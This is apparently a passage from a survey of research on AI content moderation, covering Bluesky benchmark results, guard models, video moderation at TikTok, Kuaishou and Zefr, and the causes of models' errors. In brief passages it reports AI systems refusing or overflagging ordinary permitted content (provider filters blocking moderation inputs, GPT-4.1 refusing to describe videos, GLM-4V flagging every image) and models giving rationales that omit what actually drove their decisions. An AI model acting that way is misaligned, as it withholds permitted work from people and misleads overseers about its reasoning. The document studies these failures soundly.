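Gemma 4 gave the same verdict under all four prompts on 95% of random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. But only about 2% of posts are violations, so even small changes in verdicts have large effects. In each model, the added policy text turned 1–2% of posts from flagged to allowed. That is 10 to 20 posts, nearly as many as the false alarms that remained.

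The detailed rules added both fuller definitions and exceptions, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two reduced the false alarms.

Using the full policy is slower and more expensive, though not prohibitively so. It slowed Gemma 4 from about 61 posts a minute to 49 on a single Nvidia H200 processor. Running Gemini on the whole benchmark cost $26 with definitions only and $41 with the full policy, while the cost for GPT-5.6 rose from $17 to $63.

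Gemini costs about one cent per post. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report* says users created 1.41 billion posts that year, so checking them all would cost around $14 million. Gemma 4 would need about 55 H200s running continuously for the same volume. Both estimates are probably high for an average day, because most Bluesky posts have no images and text is faster to process. However, a platform would also need spare capacity for busy hours.

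### Past decisions instead of rules

Some prompts replaced the detailed policy with past decisions, giving ten moderated examples for each label. The researchers tried choosing these examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, and by how similar they were to the post under review, and found that typical examples worked best.

| Random posts | F1 with full policy | F1 with typical examples | Violations found | Allowed posts flagged |
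|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 16, then 16 | 13, then 14 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 16, then 22 | 22, then 48 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 14, then 21 | 31, then 56 |

Gemini's drop from 0.60 to 0.59 amounts to one extra false alarm. With examples, the other two models found many more violations but also flagged about twice as many allowed posts. Examples might therefore suit a platform that uses the model as a first filter before human review.

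However, using examples almost tripled Gemini's cost compared with the full policy, to $113, and raised GPT-5.6's cost 32-fold, to $2,001. Gemma 4 became about 6.5 times slower. Examples can also trigger a provider's safety filter. Gemini rarely refused when given written rules, but with examples, Google's filter blocked up to 11.4% of moderated posts before the model could answer.

Choosing the most similar examples made the verdicts worse. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Many false positives were for rudeness. The researchers suspect the models matched superficial wording or visual cues.

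The prompt design may have encouraged this. Every prompt contained ten examples of each label, even if the post's nearest neighbours were all harmless. A harmless joke would be shown with ten similar-looking posts labelled "rude", and the model could not use the number of such examples to judge whether the joke was rude.

### Guard models on the same posts

Guard models did worse on random posts than the general-purpose models that the researchers paired them with.

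| Model and policy | F1, random posts | Violations found | Allowed posts flagged | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.14 | 10 | 104 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.24 | 12 | 62 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 0.44 | 20 | 46 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 0.13 | 23 | 315 | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Bluesky's policy | 0.35 | 21 | 75 | 1.6% |

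Meta didn't write Llama Guard's categories for Bluesky, so the model's score under them partly reflects a difference between two policies. Giving it Bluesky's policy removed many false alarms, but it still missed half the violations. On the moderated and near-moderated posts, it often passed insults and nudity that the policy names. It seems to have kept applying the standard it learned in training, as LlavaGuard did when Google's researchers gave it a new policy.

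The study treats Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.2 as the guards' base models, but neither comparison isolates the effect of safety training because the models also differ in size. Scout is much larger than Llama Guard 4. Mistral Small has 24 billion parameters, while *Shieldstral* reports that the other guard is based on Ministral-3B, which has 3 billion.

Shieldstral's F1 was 0.13 on the random posts, while its developers report an average of 83.8% on three image benchmarks. Most of this gap can be explained by how few of the random posts were violations. Shieldstral found 96% of those violations and wrongly flagged 33% of the allowed posts. If half the posts had been violations, the same error rates would have produced an F1 of 0.84. Its actual F1 was 0.67 on near-moderated posts and 0.91 on moderated ones. A classifier can therefore score well on a benchmark with many violations and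 still wrongly flag a third of a platform's allowed posts.

The set-up may also have put Shieldstral at a disadvantage. During training, the instruction field of its prompt held a brief description of the task and how strict to be, but Majumdar and colleagues put the entire policy there. They also kept the default threshold of 0.5 for all ten questions. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also lowered recall.

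Llama Guard 4's weak performance on Bluesky is less surprising than Shieldstral's, because its official results were already modest. The model card on NVIDIA's site gives an F1 of 61% for English text and 38% for prompts with a single image, on Meta's in-house test of screening AI output.

### A retest with System One models

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used ModerationBench to test two System One models, Jev and the open-source Laya. A System One model takes ordinary language as input but returns a choice from a fixed list, a probability or a score instead of a written reply, which avoids errors in parsing text. The two models can't process images, so a small VLM first described each picture in neutral words. Neither model received Bluesky's policy.

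The retest pooled 3,689 posts from the benchmark, of which 30% were violations. When Jev classified posts as "safe" or "unsafe", its F1 was 0.73, and adding the five most similar labelled posts to its input raised its F1 to 0.79. The same addition raised Laya's F1 from 0.42 to 0.46. Laya's accuracy with the added posts was 66%, lower than the 70% achieved by labelling every post safe.

Mazzoni and Failla warn against comparing these figures directly with the original ones. Pooling the sets makes the test much easier, just as it inflated the annotators' kappa. Pooling Gemini's original results this way would give an F1 of about 0.89, although its F1 on random posts was 0.60. The retest has no separate results for random posts, so it doesn't show how Jev would do on ordinary traffic.

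Similar past decisions helped here, though they had increased false alarms in the original study. One reason may be that the five nearest posts could all be safe, which made their labels informative. But those posts came from the benchmark itself, where the posts nearest a news organisation's announcement are likely to be other such announcements, all safe. The labels would probably be less informative in real traffic. Better image descriptions helped about as much as past decisions. With a different captioning model and no past decisions, Jev's F1 was also 0.79.

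Jev's confidence ratings could help a platform decide which posts to send to moderators. When its input included past decisions, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.8 on 72% of posts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

In text-only tests, Mazzoni and Failla also combined full written rules with past decisions, which the ModerationBench study had not done. On sentences covered by Facebook's hate speech policy, Jev had to pick which of 41 rules each sentence broke or answer that it broke none. It was right 29% of the time with the rules alone and 52% with five similar decisions added. On comments from six large Reddit communities, its accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, while Laya's fell slightly.

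## Models against professional reviewers on video

Most Bluesky posts are text or still pictures. A video also has motion, speech and other sound, and a violation may last only a moment. Before a VLM judges a video, software usually selects some frames, transcribes the speech and collects the title and description. The model can therefore misjudge the video because its input left out the violation.

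### Choosing the frames

The simplest method is to take evenly spaced frames. If a video lasts T seconds, a violation lasts d seconds and the software takes n frames, the chance that at least one frame shows the violation is

min(1, n × d / T)

assuming the violation is equally likely to come at any point. Suppose a member of the history forum posts a 60-second museum tour that includes a one-second shot of a bloody injury. Eight frames would catch that shot only 13% of the time. One frame per second would always catch it, but the model would have to process 60 images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, describe a moderation system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and acknowledge that a video with a violation in a single frame may escape it.

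*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company Zefr, first sampled one frame per second and found many of the frames redundant. It then switched to software that detects shot changes and keeps a few key frames. That would probably catch the injury if it appeared in a separate shot, but could miss a brief gesture in a continuous take. SafeWatch, a guard model from the paper of the same name (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), uses a small network to split a video into events that may contain unsafe behaviour, then takes one frame from each.

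Some models accept video files, but this doesn't always work better than giving them still frames and text. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared three kinds of input on 300 videos from France, Italy and Sweden. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.17 with the caption and transcript alone, 0.38 with the video file, and 0.42 with eight frames plus the caption and transcript. The eight-frame version cost about half as much as the video file. With 300 videos, the gap between 0.38 and 0.42 could easily be chance.

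The choice between giving a model the whole video file and giving it frames and text still affects how much it flags. On about 5,100 further videos, the two visual versions agreed at a kappa of only 0.61. The model flagged more videos for nudity and graphic content when it had the whole file, and more for harassment when it had frames and text.

### Speech and other sound

A transcript leaves out tone, screams, gunshots and laughter, so a joking threat between friends can look the same as a real one. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, tested how much this matters at TikTok by replacing transcripts with the audio. They used about 45,500 items for sexual content, of which 12% were violations, and about 117,400 for violence, of which 8% were. At least three people had labelled each item.

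| Area under the precision-recall curve | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, rest of the model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, whole model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Audio improved results on sexual content, but more than half of that gain came only after the researchers retrained the whole model. The gains for violence were small enough that they could be due to chance.

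A model that transcribes speech more accurately can still be worse at moderation. Ye and colleagues used the same training budget to compare a training mix that emphasised transcription with one that put more weight on other sounds and on questions about the audio. The model trained on the first mix made fewer transcription errors on a multilingual speech test (20% against 30%) but scored lower on sexual content (0.459 against 0.565) and violence (0.517 against 0.580).

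### The Zefr study

Levi and colleagues at Zefr compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Zefr has a commercial interest in such comparisons because it sells brand-safety services, which help advertisers avoid appearing beside content they dislike. The set has 500 videos in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. A "positive" video can be harmless. For example, a cartoon for toddlers counts as positive because an alcohol brand must not advertise beside it.

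About a third of the videos are in English, and the rest are in about eleven other languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Japanese. The reviewers and the models judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The researchers turned each category's policy into yes/no questions, such as whether the video features alcohol, and marked a video as positive if any answer was yes. Gemini received the video file, while the GPT and Llama models received key frames and a transcript. All the models also received the title, description and thumbnail. The dataset and an example prompt are on Zefr's *multimodal-content-moderation-data* page.

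| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on death, injury and conflict | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |

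These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The scores show what cheap models could do then, but they are little evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

All the models scored well above the F1 of 0.71 that a program would get by marking every video as positive. GPT-4o was weakest on death, injury and conflict, where it missed about 100 of 276 positive videos, possibly in part because it received images rather than video. Its F1 in that category was 0.77 with text alone and 0.76 with images added, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.79 with text alone to 0.91 with video. In the other two categories, video hardly changed Gemini's score, presumably because titles and speech usually reveal that a video is about alcohol or made for children.

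Most of the cost came from images and video. For GPT-4o, images accounted for $381 of the $419 total and didn't improve overall F1. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed about half a million tokens per video, probably because the researchers resent the video with each question. Asking several questions at once could make Gemini much cheaper still, though perhaps less accurate.

Human review cost about 65 cents per video, calculated as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about 4 cents per video. Neither figure includes the cost of building and supervising the system.

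A model can also flag harmful videos correctly from superficial clues without understanding them, so *HarmVideoBench* (2026) tests understanding with 4,137 multiple-choice questions about 1,379 videos. Its developers' base model averaged 61.7%, and a method that retrieves extra context when the model needs it raised the average to 84.4%. Missing context seems to have caused a large share of the errors, at least for that model.

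### Where the human score comes from

Professional reviewers labelled Zefr's videos, and a senior colleague then checked a sample of their work. That check produced the human F1 of 0.98. In at least one case, the senior reviewer's correction also became the final reference label. For videos outside the sample, the label is apparently just the first reviewer's verdict.

The models were therefore scored on whether they matched the reviewers' verdicts, while the reviewers were scored on whether a colleague checking their answers agreed. As in the LlavaGuard user study, seeing the verdict before judging it probably raised agreement. Mistakes that the reviewer and the checker shared would lower the models' scores but not the reviewers'.

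If another professional labelled the videos without seeing the first verdicts and scored 0.93, Gemini would trail by two points instead of seven. The reviewers may well have been better than these models, but the study can't show by how much.

### The same error rates on ordinary video

About 55% of Zefr's videos are positive, compared with 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled. The table below is calculated from the published scores, assuming that each error rate would stay the same at 3% prevalence.

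| | Negatives wrongly flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 3% | F1 at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Human reviewers | 2% | 0.98 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |

For Gemini, precision at 3% is

0.98 × 0.03 / (0.98 × 0.03 + 0.23 × 0.97) = 0.12

so seven out of eight flagged videos would be negative. The ranking of the two models also reverses. Gemini has the higher F1 on Zefr's balanced set, but GPT-4o's F1 would be about twice as high as Gemini's at 3% prevalence, because it flags far fewer negatives. An advertiser who can easily choose another video might still prefer Gemini. A platform that removes what it flags would not.

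The real error rates could be lower, because Zefr's negatives probably include many videos that resemble positives. Some categories, such as children's content, may also be much more common than 3%.

### Sending doubtful videos to reviewers

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,500 videos to test whether software can predict when a model is wrong. The nine models included slightly newer ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and were right on roughly 80–90% of the videos. Besides "yes" and "no", the possible answers were that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy's definition was inconclusive. A second, much simpler model then used these answers, the token probabilities and the first model's stated confidence to estimate how likely the verdict was to be correct. If the estimate was too low, the video went to a person.

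The test used about 300 videos for each model, including 45 that the model had got wrong. By the paper's measure, sending doubtful videos to people cut the cost of GPT-4o mini's mistakes from $42 to $22, and GPT-4o's from $42 to $29. For two other models, sending doubtful videos to people cost more than accepting all of the model's verdicts.

The cost formula overstates these savings because it counts each caught mistake twice, first by leaving its cost out of the total and then by subtracting that cost. The published figures imply that the system sent 80 of GPT-4o mini's verdicts to reviewers and caught about 36 of its 45 mistakes. At the paper's prices, the reviews and the remaining mistakes would cost about $56, more than the $42 cost of trusting the model every time.

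Catching 36 mistakes took 80 reviews, so review is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a review. Bachar and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.6, based on the customers that Zefr might lose. The ratio would be far higher for a missed suicide video on a social network.

### Judging harm instead of spotting objects

Saffari and Pierri asked whether a TikTok video was harmful under 13 categories based on the platform's guidelines, each with a one-sentence definition. Zefr's questions are more concrete. Noticing a bottle of wine, for example, takes less judgment than deciding whether a dance is sexually suggestive. The best result in Saffari and Pierri's study was Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa of 0.42, far below the 0.76 implied by Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on Zefr's videos. Because the newer model did worse, the task and the labels must account for much of the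 difference.

The labels came from graduate students who spoke the local language, not from professional moderators. Two students in each country labelled every video separately and then settled their disagreements. They worked from TikTok's public guidelines and couldn't see its internal enforcement thresholds.

Google's filter refused about 1.1% of videos in the main audit, but about 4.8% of those found by searching for nudity. The audit therefore probably underestimates how common the most explicit videos are.

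### What video platforms use

Running a large model on every upload takes too much compute for large platforms. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system at TikTok. A lightweight router compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones and filters out 97.5% of traffic. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter VLM classifies the rest. The VLM's best F1 on 50,000 videos labelled by human annotators was 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional classifier and 31.3% for an untuned version of the VLM.

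All 50,000 videos had already passed the router, so the test doesn't count violations that the router discarded. The recall of the whole system is

recall = router's recall × VLM's recall

If the router sent 70% of violations to the VLM and the VLM caught 90% of those, the platform would catch 63% of all violations. In an A/B test comparing the new system with the old one on real traffic, the number of moderation actions rose by 41% and precision rose by 19%.

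Before UNIVID makes a moderation decision, its model writes a caption of up to 150 words that emphasizes possible violations in the video. ByteDance trained the model on millions of captions. GPT-4o drafted many of these, and people then corrected them by adding missing details and the relevant policy. A filter uses the caption, the title and any on-screen text to pick out risky videos, and a smaller model then judges the frames and text. Human reviewers can check the captions, and other software can reuse them.

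Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the captions on 17,210 videos, about two thirds of which contained violations. They measured how many of the violating events each caption mentioned.

| | Violating events mentioned | Cost per million videos |
|---|---|---|
| UNIVID, 7 billion parameters | 54.3% | $180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | $3,444 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | $4,830 |

GPT-4.1 refused to describe some of the videos, which partly explains its low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the scoring, which may have inflated the scores of its own captions. UNIVID matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at about a twentieth of the cost, but UNIVID's captions left out nearly half of the violating events, so a reviewer who read only the caption would often miss the reason to remove a video.

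In simulated tests of the full system, the share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. "Overkill", the paper's term for over-enforcement, fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. The main live result covers only the filter. After its launch, the platform caught 11.5% more violations, and precision rose from 35.9% to 75.6%. That is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the platform may have contributed.

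UNIVID can also retrieve the three most similar past violations and add them to the prompt. This raised recall on previously missed violations from 51.1% to 53.6% but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%. All the retrieved cases are violations, which may make the model more likely to flag videos.

### KuaiMod: learning from cases every day

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou built its moderation system, KuaiMod, around past decisions instead of a long rulebook. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare this approach to common law, in which judges follow precedent. They gave a 20-billion-parameter model thousands of labelled videos and had it explain each label. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce these explanations and reach the verdict. When the verdict is unclear from the video alone, the model also considers users' comments.

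Kuaishou can update KuaiMod daily. The company looks for videos where the model's verdict conflicts with users' reactions, has people review them, and retrains the model on a few hundred cases. Reviewers can agree with the model's verdict, so a video isn't classified as a violation just because many people dislike it.

On a test of 1,000 videos, KuaiMod was 92.4% accurate, compared with 76.2% for GPT-4o and 82.3% for another 7-billion-parameter VLM trained on the same videos. But the test leaves out most borderline cases. The allowed videos came from a high-quality queue and had no user reports, while the violations came from videos with many reports, dislikes or negative comments. The researchers then kept only videos on which the annotators agreed. They describe KuaiMod's accuracy as comparable to human review, but the comparison includes no separate score for human reviewers.

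In live A/B tests, KuaiMod classified videos with more than five user reports, and the platform stopped promoting those classified as violations. The rate of user reports fell by 24% on one Kuaishou service and 19% on another. However, hiding every reported video would also lower that rate, so the result doesn't show how many of KuaiMod's classifications were correct.

### Whether these systems read the policy

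UNIVID's final prompt asks about "inappropriate, disruptive, or harmful content" but contains no policy, so the model relies on what it learned in training. KuaiMod's rules also come mainly from its training cases. TikTok's two-stage system can include a definition of the issue in its prompt, but adding one to the fine-tuned model's prompt slightly lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, from 68.7% to 67.6%. The model had apparently already learned the definitions from its training labels. These platforms change their rules mostly by supplying new cases, so their systems are closer to a classifier that takes only the content, f(x), than to one that also takes a policy, f(x, P).

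SafeWatch takes a written policy as input. It processes each rule separately so that the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict. For each rule, it keeps only the most relevant parts of the frames. Discarding up to 90% of the visual input lowered its performance by less than 1%.

On its developers' real-world videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy across six categories, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o. Its lead was smaller in three categories that weren't in its training data: 81.8% against 77.0% on child safety, 87.8% against 85.6% on firearms, and 78.5% against 67.3% on road accidents. When Chen and colleagues changed the policy to exempt one randomly chosen subcategory, SafeWatch was 64.5% accurate and GPT-4o 41.7%. These averages don't show how often SafeWatch changed its verdict on the exempted videos, which a test of policy flips would measure.

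The comparison with people is also indirect, because several AI models proposed and debated the labels for SafeWatch's videos, and people checked only a sample from each batch.

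## Where verdicts depart from what the policy intends

A model's verdict may be right even when it differs from the reference label. The policy's wording may not express its purpose exactly, and either the human moderator or the model may misapply that wording to a post. A benchmark score measures only how well the model's verdicts match the human decisions.

### Which part is out of line

In the simplest pattern, the human reviewer applies the policy as intended and the model does not. One video in Zefr's study discusses caffeine addiction in Japanese. The reviewer marked it negative under the policy on drugs, alcohol and tobacco, but all six models marked it positive. Levi and colleagues suspect that the association with addiction led to the error, and that the models may also have processed the Japanese poorly.

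Human reviewers can also be wrong. Another of Zefr's videos features Dexter, a fictional serial killer. The first reviewer decided it didn't belong in the death, injury and military conflict category, but all six models put it there, and a senior reviewer later corrected the label to match. The first reviewer may not have recognised the character, or may have thought that fiction didn't count. Without the correction, the study would have counted six correct verdicts as false positives.

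Sometimes a moderator follows a policy's wording but defeats its purpose. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) describes a case from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", because "cowardly" is a negative claim about someone's character. The Board found that the removal followed Facebook's rules but overturned it because it conflicted with the company's stated values and with international human rights law. A classifier that removed the comment would have applied the rules correctly and still disagreed with the Board's decision.

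A model and a platform can also depart from a policy's wording in the same way. The VLMs tested on Bluesky flagged most of the posts that the platform had labelled but Majumdar and colleagues considered allowed. If the researchers read the policy correctly, a test scored against Bluesky's labels would have counted these shared mistakes as correct.

Sometimes the people who write a policy haven't settled what they want. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its journalistic and historical importance. A model that removed the photograph would have agreed with Facebook's first decision but not its second.

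### Misperceiving the image

A model can misread the content before it applies the policy, as when the blood around an animal misled the VLM in the CLUE experiments. The cause of other errors is less clear. All six models in Zefr's study classified a video of someone in a furry costume telling a children's story as not children's content. They may have failed to follow the story, or followed it but associated the costume with adults.

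To check whether a model has misperceived the content, a tester can ask it what the person is wearing, what they are doing and whom the story is for. If the answers are right but the verdict is wrong, perception isn't the problem. Song and colleagues separated facts from rules in the same way for their labels. A tester can also use the edited image pairs from Piao and colleagues to check whether a model detects the decisive detail.

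In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 did far better on nudity under the policy for medical sites than under the familiar policies. If the pictures were about equally clear, GPT-5.4 can recognise nudity well enough but has more trouble applying some of the rules about it. Song and colleagues suggest that many models find nudity and violence easier because the evidence is plain to see, but their results show that seeing the evidence is not enough to reach the right verdict.

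### Ideas of harm that override the policy

A model may recognise the handgun in the museum case but flag the picture because it has learned that guns are dangerous, even when the policy allows historical displays. Song and colleagues describe this as a common failure, in which models notice something risky and don't revise the verdict when the policy permits it. The clearest documented example is GLM-4V, which flagged every image under SafeEditBench's most permissive policy, although that policy states that the platform doesn't remove content merely for being offensive.

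Testing the handgun image under two policies, as the Policy Shift Score does, can show that a model ignores the difference between the policies, but not why. The model may have missed the display case. If it identifies the gun as being in a museum and still flags it, a tester can keep the structure of the rule and change the object, for example by prohibiting pictures of umbrellas except in museum displays. A model that allows the museum umbrella but flags the museum gun can apply the exception, but its bias against guns overrides it.

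### Missed exceptions for medicine, news and art

A platform can easily lose exceptions when it shortens its policy. Majumdar and colleagues' prompts with past decisions left out the exceptions, and Gemma 4 then flagged 27 Bluesky-labelled posts that it had allowed under the full policy. The human labels supported allowing 22 of them. One of those posts read "Performative horseshit", which the full policy's exemption for crude language probably covers. The past decisions may also have caused some of these false alarms, since adding them was the other change to the prompts.

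Models can also apply exceptions that a policy doesn't contain. Bluesky's guidelines permit violence in clearly fictional or artistic contexts, but permitted content may still need a label. The detailed rules in Majumdar and colleagues' prompt apply the "graphic media" label to dead bodies played by actors in makeup and to autopsy photographs, with no exemption for medical teaching. The "nudity" label explicitly includes artistic nudity. A model that exempts art and medicine, as many platforms do, would pass a nude painting or an autopsy photograph that the prompt requires it to flag.

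To test an exception, researchers can delete it from the policy and rerun the model on images that only this exception protects. Deleting the exception changes the correct verdict from "allowed" to "violating". A model that returns "violating" both times did not apply the exception, and one that returns "allowed" both times was relying on something other than the exception.

### Misleading words

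Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama flagged a video titled "grass dealer" as drug content, although it was about a lawn-care company. The other four models classified it correctly. All three Gemini models classified adult content about "sex toys" as children's content, and Levi and colleagues think the word "toys" is the likely reason.

Changing only the title would test that explanation. If "grass dealer" becomes "lawn-care company" and the verdict changes, the model was relying on the title. Testers should also put "grass dealer" in the title of an unrelated gardening video to see whether the phrase alone triggers a false alarm.

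### Languages other than English

Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. But a larger study of memes shows that comparing languages is tricky. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on memes originally made in six languages, rather than translated from English. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's macro-F1 without examples in the prompt.

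| Language of the memes | English prompt | Prompt in the memes' language | Hateful memes in the source dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.756 | 0.765 | 13% |
| Italian | 0.676 | 0.592 | 50% |
| Spanish | 0.651 | 0.706 | 17% |
| English | 0.650 | 0.650 | 36% |
| German | 0.635 | 0.708 | 58% |
| Bengali | 0.610 | 0.607 | 37% |

Gemini did better on Arabic memes than on English ones, but the datasets cover different subjects and have different shares of hateful memes, so we can't conclude that it understands Arabic better. Comparisons with the other languages have further problems, since the Spanish dataset has three labels instead of two and the German one has only 179 memes.

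Translation gives a more direct comparison because the meme stays the same. When Wang and colleagues machine-translated the captions, every model did worse. In one Arabic meme, someone in a lovers' quarrel says what literally translates as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers understand this as harmless exaggeration, roughly "you've put me off dating", but in English it sounds like hatred of women, and it produced a false positive. Native speakers had rated the Arabic-to-English translations 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so a translation that people consider good can still mislead a classifier. The researchers did not translate text inside the images, and the resulting mixture of languages may account for some of the drop in performance.

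Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their recommendation to write the prompt in the language of the memes. Without examples, native-language prompts lowered the average score of four of the six models they compared. They helped more often when the prompt included one example per label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic text, found that English prompts did better in 34 of 40 settings. A platform should test prompts in both languages on untranslated posts that fluent speakers have labelled.

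### Missing threads, links and speakers

Some verdicts are wrong because the model never received the information needed to decide the case. Huang gives the example "William is such a Cheesehead". An American would probably take this to mean that William supports the Green Bay Packers, a football team, but it may remind a Dutch reader of a slur from the Second World War. The right verdict depends on who is speaking and to whom, so reading the sentence more carefully won't help.

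The same is true of slurs that members of a group have reclaimed and use among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that automated moderation doesn't capture communities' varied attitudes towards such language. Members of a group may disagree about whether a word is acceptable, so knowing that the speaker belongs to the group isn't always enough.

Researchers can show people and the model a post, first by itself and then with the thread, the linked page or information about the speaker. If both change their decisions in the same way, missing context was the problem. If only the people change theirs, the model can't use the context, so supplying more of it won't help.

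### When two models cite different rules

Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 the full policy and compared their verdicts on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. They also analysed the policy passages that each model quoted after its verdict.

By one count, the policy has 177 rules: 11 label definitions, 88 statements of rationale and 78 details. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of them, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Neither model cited 40.1% of the rules. The figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 were similar. Every post in the set has one of nine labels, so rules about copyright, impersonation and ban evasion would rarely apply. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the policy the models overlooked. Measuring that would require someone to mark the rules that apply to each post.

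The researchers then ranked the rules by how often each model cited them. When the two models gave the same label, the rankings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. When the labels differed, the correlation was 0.58. For Gemma 4 and Gemini, the correlation was 0.87 when the labels matched and 0.48 when they differed.

Part of that fall is automatic. If one model answers "porn" and the other answers "sexual", each will quote the definition of its own label, whatever led it to that answer. The rankings also pool all the posts, so a correlation of 0.82 doesn't mean that the models cited the same rule for the same post. If the rankings include all 177 rules, the 71 that neither model cited tie at the bottom of both lists, which raises the correlation.

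### Ambiguous policy or mistaken model

Two of the researchers judged each disputed post separately. They chose which model had made the better decision, and then which had given better policy support for its decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 on decisions and 0.25 on policy support. The annotators had agreed far better when they labelled the whole benchmark. Agreement fell partly because disputed posts are harder and the new questions had four possible answers.

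When Gemma 4 chose "sexual" and Qwen3.5 chose "porn", the researchers preferred Gemma 4's decision 89% of the time. The policy seems clear in these cases, and Qwen3.5 probably misapplied it. When Gemma 4 chose "rude" and Qwen3.5 applied no label, the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 cited the exceptions. These disagreements matter more than those between "sexual" and "porn" because they determine whether a post gets any label.

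Neither model is consistently stricter than the other. Qwen3.5 labelled a post about a government body as a threat because it included the words "Kill it with fire!", while Gemma 4 allowed it as political criticism. Gemma 4 labelled "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, and Qwen3.5 allowed it. Each model quoted the policy's exemption for vigorous debate in the case it allowed. The policy does not make clear how far that exemption covers talk of violence, and the models may also be applying it inconsistently.

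The disputes seem to come from both an ambiguous policy and mistaken models, in proportions that vary by label. Bluesky's policy team could separate the two by having its members review disputed posts independently. If they agreed on a post, their intent would be clear, and they could rewrite the rule to match. If a model still got the post wrong under the new wording, the error would come from the model. If the members disagreed, no model could be right or wrong about the post until the team decided how to label it.

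### Why a cited rule may not have produced the verdict

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which sound right to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect what determined the answer. The citations in Majumdar and colleagues' study could be either. A model that flagged the museum handgun because it tends to flag guns in general could still quote a firearms rule when asked for one.

Asking for the reasoning before the verdict doesn't solve this. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a study of text guard models, regenerated the reasoning and found that the verdict almost never changed. It concludes that the verdict is set before the model writes the reasoning. That is possible, but sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict most of the time.

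*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, though from outside moderation. It changed one factor at a time in a set of decisions and checked whether the models' rationales mentioned that factor. Changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions, but only 20–68% of the rationales acknowledged the framing. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increase in probability in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

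A counterfactual test does the same for a moderation rule. Suppose a model allows the handgun on the history forum and cites the exception for museum displays. If the exception decided the case, these changes should have the following results:

| Change | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete the museum exception | violating |
| Edit the image so that the gun lies on a shop counter | violating |
| Delete the rule about bloody injuries | allowed |
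| Reword the exception without changing its meaning | allowed |

The last two rows are controls. Without them, a model that changes its answer after any edit would appear to be following the exception. Researchers can also measure the effect of a rule r on the probability of a "violating" verdict:

effect of r = p(violating | x, P without r) − p(violating | x, P)

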